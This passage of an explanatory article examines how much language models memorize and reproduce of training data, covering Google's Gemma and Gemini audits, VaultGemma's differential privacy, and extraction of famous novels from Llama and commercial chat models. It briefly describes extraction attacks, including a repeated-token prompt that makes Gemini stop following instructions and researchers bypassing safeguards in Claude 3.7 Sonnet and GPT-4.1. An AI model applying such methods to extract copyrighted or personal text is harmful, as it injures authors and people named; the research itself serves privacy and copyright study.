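A fair test of that question would use the same passages for both models, each with the same number of exact and near copies in both corpora. The openings and continuations should be the same length in characters, because the models' tokenizers divide text differently. The scoring method and false-positive rate should also be the same, but each model would need its own threshold, since a better model predicts unseen text better. The controls should come from a similar period after each model's cutoff, so that new subjects are about equally unfamiliar to both.

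Researchers could already come close to this by testing Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B on older Wikipedia articles that appear in both corpora. This would show which model reproduces them more readily, but it would not isolate the effect of curation, because OLMo 2 also trained on far more text. Even the smallest OLMo 2 model trained on more than 4 trillion tokens, at least 13 times as many as Pythia, and Hubble's results suggest that a larger corpus alone reduces memorization. To isolate the effect of curation, researchers would have to train the same model for the same number of tokens on a lightly cleaned corpus and on a curated one, with the same planted passages in both.

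## Gemma and Gemini: the developer's own audits

Outsiders can run a matched comparison on OLMo 2 because its training corpus is public. Google keeps the training corpora of its Gemini and Gemma models private, so only Google can prompt those models with passages from their training data and check the continuations. Its published results cover several generations of models and are the main public series of memorization audits by a frontier developer.

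### How Google runs the test

Google's audits use the standard extraction test. For *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first Gemma models, Google sampled 10,000 documents from each training corpus, prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of each document, and compared the output with the next 50. It counted exact matches and approximate ones with an edit distance of up to 10%. Later audits kept these lengths and limits but used larger samples. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google tested more than 700,000 documents.

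The choice of test passages can change how models compare on memorization. Google had compared two earlier models, PaLM and PaLM 2, on text that both had trained on. By the same procedure, the first Gemma models appeared to memorize much less than PaLM, but their training data had little overlap with PaLM's. When Google estimated the memorization rate across all of Gemma's training data, the rate was comparable to PaLM's.

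The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a sample "distributed uniformly across different corpora", which could mean equal numbers from each corpus or numbers in proportion to each corpus's size. Suppose code makes up 10% of the training data and the model reproduces 1% of it, while web pages make up the other 90% and the model reproduces 0.01% of them. For the same model, a proportional sample would give a rate of 0.11%, and an equal split would give 0.51%.

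A uniform sample works well for estimating an average, but it contains few of the heavily repeated passages that models memorize most. The test also misses passages that a model would produce only after several attempts, like the one Hayes and colleagues describe.

### What the audits found

Google plots most of the rates on logarithmic charts and describes them in words. The table summarizes its descriptions.

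| Models | Exact matches | Approximate matches compared with exact | Personal information in memorized output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Comparable to PaLM | About 1.5 times as many | Some, none highly sensitive |
| Gemini 1.5 | Higher than Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | 14 times as many | None highly sensitive |
| Gemma 2 | Below 0.1% | Equal or somewhat higher | Very little, none highly sensitive |
| Gemma 3 | Much lower than all earlier models | About 24 times as many | None observed |
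| Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | Much lower than all earlier models | No average given | None observed |

Google breaks down Gemma 2's memorization results by source in *Gemma 2* (2024). The models memorized more from code, Wikipedia-style text and science than from other sources, but less from every source than the first Gemma models did.

Google ran a detection tool over the outputs that matched training text to look for personal information. The tool recognizes many formats but ignores context, so Google expects many false alarms and an overestimate of how much personal information the outputs contain. In Gemma 2, the tool flagged lower-severity personal information at a rate of 0.00026%, or about one in 385,000, which the report describes as a share of the memorized data. That is hard to believe, because a single flagged output would then imply about 385,000 memorized outputs. At a memorization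 rate below 0.1%, finding that many would require testing more than 385 million passages. The figure is more likely a share of all the passages tested.

The later finding of no personal information is reassuring about the average document, but it rests on few outputs. If a model reproduced 0.01% of 700,000 passages, the tool would have only 70 outputs to search. Finding no personal information in those 70 is compatible with a true share of up to about 4% of reproduced passages containing it. The audits also test only whether a model reveals a private detail when continuing the document that contains it, whereas the experiments with Enron addresses recovered details by asking about a person by name.

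Google also tested whether someone without access to Gemini's training data could extract text from it. Nasr and colleagues had found that filling a chat model's context with one repeated token can make it stop following its instructions and output training text. Google tried this 3,750 times with 125 different characters. The Gemini 2.5 models stopped following their instructions in about 59% of attempts, and roughly 0.2% of what followed matched training data. If that percentage counts outputs, four or five outputs matched. Google found that the matches were often boilerplate code or web content.

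The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the data to reduce recitation and remove certain personal information, but it gives no memorization rate. Google may have run the audit without reporting the result. Without a figure, readers can't tell whether the decline continued in Gemma 4.

### Did curation lower the rates?

Curation probably contributed to the decline. Larger models usually memorize more, yet Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights memorized less than the first Gemma with 7 billion. The drop between the first two generations of Gemma appeared in every type of source, so a shift from code to web text can't explain it. Google filtered the data specifically to reduce recitation, and it introduced new filtering and deduplication methods for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Approximate matches also became less common from one Gemini generation to the next. This is the pattern one would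 expect from the experiments on C4.

*VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a later experimental model, instead attributes the decline across Gemma generations to changes in the training architecture and recipe.

One of these changes is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". In ordinary training, if a document reads "the meeting moved to Thursday", each update pushes the probability of "Thursday" towards 100%. In distillation, the target is the probability the teacher gives to "Thursday", perhaps 15%. This does little to teach the student the exact wording of a rare passage unless the teacher has memorized it. Google trained all the Gemma 3 models by distillation, using 256 tokens sampled from the teacher's predictions at each position.

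Distillation is a weaker explanation for the trend in Gemini. Google distilled the smaller models in both the 1.5 and 2.5 generations, so distillation alone can't explain a difference between the generations, though a change in how much the teacher models memorized could. Google did not distill Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that model's memorization rate would be especially informative, but Google does not discuss it separately.

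A larger corpus can also reduce memorization, as Hubble showed. The four sizes of Gemma 3 fit this pattern. The models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights each trained on about 1,000 tokens per weight, and the 27-billion-weight model on about 520. Their memorization rates differed only slightly. The 1-billion-weight model trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight and memorized less than the others, although its small size could explain that too. But corpus size can't explain much of the drop in memorization from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, because the largest Gemma 2 model trained on 13 trillion tokens and the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion, some of them from images.

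The samples changed as well, because Google tested each model on its own training data. Gemma 3's data contained more non-English text, which its tokenizer divides differently, so fifty tokens may cover a different amount of text than in earlier audits. Neither change seems large enough to produce a steep decline, but both make it harder to tell how much of the decline comes from better data.

Newer models often reproduce a passage with a few tokens changed. Between the first Gemma models and Gemma 3, the ratio of approximate to exact matches rose about 16-fold, from about 1.5 to about 24. With that increase, if exact matches had become 100 times rarer, approximate matches would have become only about six times rarer. Google calls approximate memorization less severe. That is reasonable if the changed tokens are the sensitive ones, such as the digits of a phone number, but a page of a novel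 with one word in ten changed is still recognizably the same page.

The ratio of approximate to exact matches is uncertain. It did not rise steadily, since Gemma 2 had few extra approximate matches, and it becomes unstable when there are very few exact matches. Some approximate matches may also be coincidences, because a model that has learned a common template can get 45 of 50 tokens right without having seen the document. Google did not report a control test on unseen text, which would show how often this happens.

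Curation probably accounts for part of the decline. The audits can't show how much, because Google changed the data, the training method and the sample at the same time.

### VaultGemma's mathematical guarantee

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the same data as Gemma 2 but with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model.

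Training uses batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. For each sequence, the program calculates how that sequence alone would change the weights, and scales the change down if it exceeds a fixed size. It then averages the changes and adds random noise. The model still learns patterns that many sequences share, because the noise mostly hides only the effect of individual sequences.

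This gives a guarantee about any event, such as the finished model producing a certain passage. Let P(with) be the probability of the event when the training data include a particular sequence, and P(without) the probability when they do not. Then

P(with) ≤ e^2 × P(without) + 1.1 × 10^−10.

Including the sequence can make the event at most e^2 (about 7.4) times as likely, apart from the tiny added term.

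The guarantee covers a single sequence, not a person or a document. If a passage appears in several sequences, each one can add to its influence, and Google deliberately repeated some documents up to seven times. Applying the inequality k times gives the limit for k sequences. The table shows this limit for a passage that the model would otherwise produce once in a trillion attempts.

| Sequences containing the passage | Highest chance per attempt that the guarantee allows |
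|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8.5 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 7 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 110 |
| 13 or more | No limit |

These are worst cases, and real memorization is probably far below them. But they show that the formal guarantee is very strong for a passage that appears once and meaningless for one that appears in dozens of sequences, such as a phone number on 50 web pages.

The noise also makes the model less capable. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 40% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. Google compares VaultGemma's overall ability to that of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

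Google ran its usual audit on VaultGemma, using roughly one million training passages. It detected no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had some.

### Testing VaultGemma on repeated passages

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) used passages that a model was much more likely to have memorized. They came from Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), a benchmark built from the Pile. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its 50-token opening has only one continuation there. The benchmark excludes continuations that just repeat the same few tokens. After the text was converted to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages were usable.

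| Model | Exact matches, one attempt | Matches with up to 10% altered, one attempt | Exact matches, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not reported |

When the researchers required 75 matching tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still completed 4.3% of the passages and Gemma 2 2B completed 7.8%.

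Google's 0% and this 7.6% can both be correct because they describe different text. Most passages in a uniform sample of a web corpus probably occur only once or a few times. The guarantee is strongest for such passages, and even ordinary models memorize little of them. The benchmark's designers wanted passages that were fairly easy to extract, so they included only those that a model could already reproduce exactly when given an opening of some length.

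If a test finds no memorized passages in a million, the true rate could also be as high as about three in a million. Google's corpus of 13 trillion tokens contains about 130 billion stretches of 100 tokens, so as many as 390,000 of them could be extractable.

The two results limit how common passages like the benchmark's can be in the corpus. If VaultGemma completes 7.6% of such passages, they can make up at most about one in 25,000 of the corpus, or Google would very likely have found some that the model completes. Text that models can complete is much more common in the Pile, where Pythia 12B reproduced 1.62% of its training sequences. Pythia's size and its training without noise explain part of that difference, but Google's filtering may also contribute.

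Still, zero is a surprisingly low count. In the test by Carlini and colleagues, GPT-2 completed about 2% of random Pile passages that it had not trained on. That test used much longer prompts, but a sample of a million training passages should include at least a few number sequences that VaultGemma could continue from 50 tokens. Google may have removed predictable text from the corpus or the test, although it does not describe doing so for VaultGemma.

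### How far the re-test can be trusted

Diwan and colleagues knew that the passages were in the Pile, but not whether they were in Google's corpus. Some may be missing from it, which would make 7.6% an underestimate for passages the model did train on. Others may appear in it hundreds of times. Under the limits above, five copies could not make an otherwise very unlikely passage extractable, so the passages VaultGemma memorized probably had many more copies or near-copies, each of which would count as a separate sequence.

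Some completions are hard to explain unless the text was in Google's corpus. The researchers report that VaultGemma supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that is practically impossible to guess. It also produced standard code that Apple's development software adds to new iPhone apps, which appears in many public code collections. Neither text is private, but the hash is good evidence that training with differential privacy did not prevent all memorization of repeated text.

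The overall rate is less certain because the researchers ran no controls on unseen text. Choosing passages that another model could reproduce favours predictable text as well as memorized text. Excluding continuations that repeat tokens removes some predictable text, but not, for example, numbered lists. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the repeated Pile passages that Carlini and colleagues used. A matched comparison could therefore lower VaultGemma's 7.6% rate considerably, though not necessarily by 6 points, because the two sets of passages differ.

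Missing controls also affect the estimate of how much differential privacy helps. VaultGemma completed about 30% fewer passages than Gemma 2 2B. If each model could have completed 3% of the passages without training on them, subtracting that leaves 4.6% for VaultGemma and 7.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a 42% reduction. But Gemma 2 2B is more than twice as large as VaultGemma, which tends to increase memorization. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also worse than both at predicting text in general, so some of its lower rate may reflect weaker ability instead of better privacy.

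In a separate test, the researchers looked for personal details with prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is". They combined six templates with ten common first names and ran 200 queries. In two cases, a web search confirmed that the details belonged to real people. One output contained the web address of a British local council and an email address that exists there.

This is very weak evidence of memorization, and Diwan and colleagues say it is not calibrated. The model may have guessed the email address from the council's domain and a common name. The researchers confirmed only the country code of the phone number in the same output. The 1% success rate also means little, because six templates and ten names give only 60 different prompts. Most of the 200 queries therefore repeated earlier ones and, with greedy decoding, would have produced the same output.

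Google could resolve most of these doubts because it can search its own corpus. It could count the exact and near copies of each benchmark passage, report how VaultGemma's completion rate changes with that count, and run the same test on similar passages that are not in the corpus.

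## Books: extraction from Llama 3.1 and commercial models

Google's audits average over random passages, so a model could score very low on them and still store a few works almost in full. Famous books are a good test of this because they are long, researchers can check the output against a purchased copy, and many are in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and other developers trained on.

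In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3. They picked half at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and ran probabilistic extraction at each position, with the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the last 50 as the continuation. This gave about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*.

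They summarized the results as coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one continuation whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose only two 200-character continuations on a 1,000-character page reach the threshold, and they overlap by 50 characters. Together they span 350 characters, so coverage is 35%. Each character lies in roughly 20 overlapping continuations and only one has to reach the threshold, so coverage is usually higher than the share of continuations that do.

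### Low averages and whole novels

At a threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. But it covered nearly all of *1984* and 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows coverage at two higher thresholds for the Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

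| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% threshold | *Harry Potter*, 50% threshold | *Sandman Slim*, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Models from different developers vary widely in how much of a book they memorize. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B but 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Tests on Pythia alone would have suggested that even very famous novels are safe from extraction. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions generally memorized more of specific books than older ones. Developers usually enlarge their corpora between generations, which by itself should dilute each book, so some other change probably outweighed dilution.

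Coverage in this test can understate how much of a book a model has memorized. For *Beloved*, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. Better guessing does not explain the increase. In a novel published after the model's training cutoff, no continuation except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of even 10^−15 at any prompt length.

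Coverage also doesn't show that anyone could recover a book they don't have, because the tester supplies the true text before every continuation. In one extreme case, though, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D", with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers added only the chapter headings, at points where the model would otherwise have stopped. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports reconstructing a close version of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens with Llama 3 70B.

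### Why memorized text can be impractical to extract

A threshold of 0.1% misses text that a model has memorized more weakly. For the census in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues set a much lower threshold for each book by comparing it with a newer book by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. They removed older text that the newer book quotes, scored the rest, and used the highest score as the threshold. For *The Hunger Games*, the newer book was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

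| Book | Coverage at the book's own threshold | Coverage at a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

A fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one continuation above its threshold. The book is also in Books3, so being in the training data was not enough for a book to be memorized.

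The model shows evidence of having memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book can be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Both figures come from the same probabilities but use different thresholds. A 50-token continuation counts as memorized if its probability is above 10^−21, an average of about 38% per token. No passage of the newer book exceeded that threshold. A continuation needs a probability of about 0.00003, an average of 81% per token, to have a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. If up to 5 of the 50 tokens may differ, the extractable share rises to at least 18.7%.

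The lower threshold is less certain than those in the Wikipedia tests of OLMo 2, because it comes from a single comparison book and has no known false-positive rate. A different book might have given a higher threshold. But coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* stays above half even at a threshold 100,000 times higher, so the finding of extensive memorization does not depend on the threshold's exact value.

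The difference between memorized and extractable text may matter in court. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract.

### Four commercial models

Developers of most commercial models release neither the weights nor the full probabilities, so outsiders cannot run a census on them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked from the models' output alone. In August and September 2025 they tested four models on 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them. From each book, they supplied only a short piece of the opening. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

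| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* extracted | Longest block, in words | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues also extracted more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. They extracted no text of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1 that met their standard, and their attempts to extract *The Duchess War* failed at the first step on all four models.

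The models can't be ranked by these figures, because the settings differed and most results come from the most successful run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect refusals more than memorization. Chat training can hide memorization without removing it, as it did with ChatGPT in 2023. The researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two models.

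Ahmed and colleagues did not have access to the training data, so they had to infer that it included the books. Their main argument is that a language model might produce a few words of a novel by coincidence, but is very unlikely to produce thousands in the right order. The prompts contained almost none of this text. The books had also been available in common training collections for years before the models' training cutoffs. As a control, the researchers tested a novel published on July 31, 2025, and all four models failed at the first step.

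This is strong evidence that the extracted text was in the training data in some form. It doesn't identify the source, which could be a pirated collection, a purchased copy or a set of web pages. A failed extraction also doesn't show that a book was absent. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these results don't show how much the newer models have memorized or would reproduce.

### What finetuning brings back

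Ma and colleagues measured how much memorized text chat training hides. They prompted versions of Llama 3.1 70B with 500-token passages from nine books and compared the next 30 tokens each version generated with the original text. The base model reproduced *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* almost perfectly, while the chat version scored very low on all nine books. After the researchers finetuned the chat version on 500 or 1,000 passages from other books, its score for *Alice* rose to about 90%, and its scores for four more books rose noticeably.

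Two of the nine books were added to Project Gutenberg, the library the researchers used, only after the model's training data cutoff, and their scores stayed low after finetuning. Finetuning had therefore restored the model's access to text it had already stored, as reinforcement learning on harmless facts had done for Enron email addresses.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They finetuned the models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of passages from 81 books that were not in the finetuning data. Before finetuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row. After finetuning, the models reproduced runs of more than 460 consecutive words and, by the researchers' measure, up to 85–90% of some books. Finetuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models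 to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

The percentages are harder to interpret than the long runs. Liu and colleagues generated 100 outputs for each passage and counted every match of at least five words anywhere in the book. In September 2026, Cooper, who led the two Llama studies, argued in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that five words are far too few, since researchers usually require about 37. A detailed summary can also supply names and phrases that a capable model reassembles into the original wording. Liu and colleagues did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

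One of the study's own experiments supports the criticism. When Liu and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead of novels, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest copied run stayed at 18 words. The coverage measure can therefore rise considerably without any increase in long copying.

Cooper also objected that the paper did not report how long the matches were. A later version does, and most of them are short. For models finetuned on Murakami, average coverage was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words came from matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% from runs of at least 50. These long runs therefore made up about 3% of an average book. The share was far higher for some books, with GPT-4o reproducing 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of that length.

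The later version also estimates how much overlap arises by chance. Text that the models generated for one book scored 11% on average when compared with an unrelated book, well below the main results. This comparison doesn't test whether summaries reveal a book's wording, because the summaries described a different book from the one used for scoring. A test on new novels, with summaries of those same novels, would account for both chance overlap and wording revealed by the summaries.

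Cooper accepts that the long runs are real and that finetuning can reveal memorization, so the dispute is mainly about how much memorization there is. The 85–90% figure is not comparable with the 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code* or the 95.8% for *Harry Potter*, which are based on much longer matches. It also doesn't mean a user could read most of a book this way, because the fragments are scattered through about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains, and sorting them requires the book itself.

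### Why deduplication may not protect a famous book

Models memorize popular books more. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between their coverage measure and a book's number of ratings on Goodreads. Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 using a different measure and mostly different books.

Popular books are probably easier to extract because their text appears more often in training data, rather than because of fame alone. In Hubble, popularity made little or no difference when popular and obscure books had the same number of planted copies.

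Deduplication removes identical copies of a novel, but much of the repetition takes other forms. Editions differ in spelling, line breaks and forewords. Reviews, study guides and fan sites quote passages, and some pages reproduce whole chapters. A program that compares whole documents would almost never match a one-chapter web page to the full novel, and a search for repeated strings can miss a chapter with different formatting.

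Models can memorize parts of a book from quotations alone. The seven largest models in the 2025 study had all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, both widely quoted online. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power* it could reproduce were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

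Liu and colleagues searched two filtered web corpora, one used for OLMo 2 and the other for Olmo 3, for the 50 longest runs of text their models had copied from each book. About 90% of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match in either corpus. When they ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% had no match. Most of these long passages were therefore still present in at least one corpus, in a slightly different form.

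The researchers emphasize the passages they did not find. Because 80 of the 81 books are also in pirated collections, they conclude that developers probably trained on complete copies. That is plausible, but the passages they found show that web pages could also have contributed. The three models memorized largely the same parts of the same books, which fits both explanations, since the developers may have used the same book collections or crawled the same quotations.

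Developers may also repeat novels on purpose, as the Olmo developers do with other text they rate highly. This would restore some of the repetition that deduplication removed.

All of this is inference for Llama 3.1 and the commercial models, because their developers have not published the corpora and outsiders can't count how many copies, excerpts and deliberate repeats of a book went into training. Results from Apertus, whose developers do document their data, offer some support. The few book passages it reproduced came from famous works with many other versions in the corpus.

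### What books reveal about private text

The results for famous books are most relevant to private text that many sites have copied, such as a leaked document or a viral post. A low average extraction rate would not protect the people named in such text, and neither would deduplication that misses excerpts and altered versions.

Most personal web pages are more like *Sandman Slim*, which no tested model memorized much. They probably appear even less often in training data, because published novels usually have reviews and excerpts online. Results for Wikipedia also suggest low rates for ordinary text. At the 0.1% threshold, Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of tested Wikipedia passages exactly and 2.57% with small changes allowed. These shares of passages are not directly comparable with coverage of a book, and they may be higher than for other text because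 many websites copy Wikipedia.

But low coverage is less reassuring for personal information than for novels. A novel as a whole is safe if a model can reproduce only 0.4% of it, but the same share of someone's website could include a phone number.

Short details can also be easier to extract than the census suggests. A 50-token passage with an average probability of 38% per token is practically impossible to sample. A ten-token phone number with the same average would have a probability of 0.38^10, or about one in 16,000, and someone could make that many attempts. But digits are harder to predict than ordinary prose, so a model that has weakly memorized a page may give the number a much lower probability than that.

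In other ways, private details are harder to extract than books. Anyone can prompt a model with the opening of a famous novel and compare the output with a published copy. An attacker looking for a private detail usually doesn't have the text that preceded it in the training data, or a reliable way to recognize the right answer. The attacker can avoid the first problem by asking about the person by name, but tests on books do not measure how well such questions work.

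The finetuning studies also don't show whether further training could make a model reproduce a page that appeared only once in its training data. Recall improved most for popular books, which had probably appeared many times. Researchers could test this on Olmo 3 by choosing personal pages from its public corpus, counting their exact and near copies, and measuring how well the model recalls them before and after finetuning on unrelated text.
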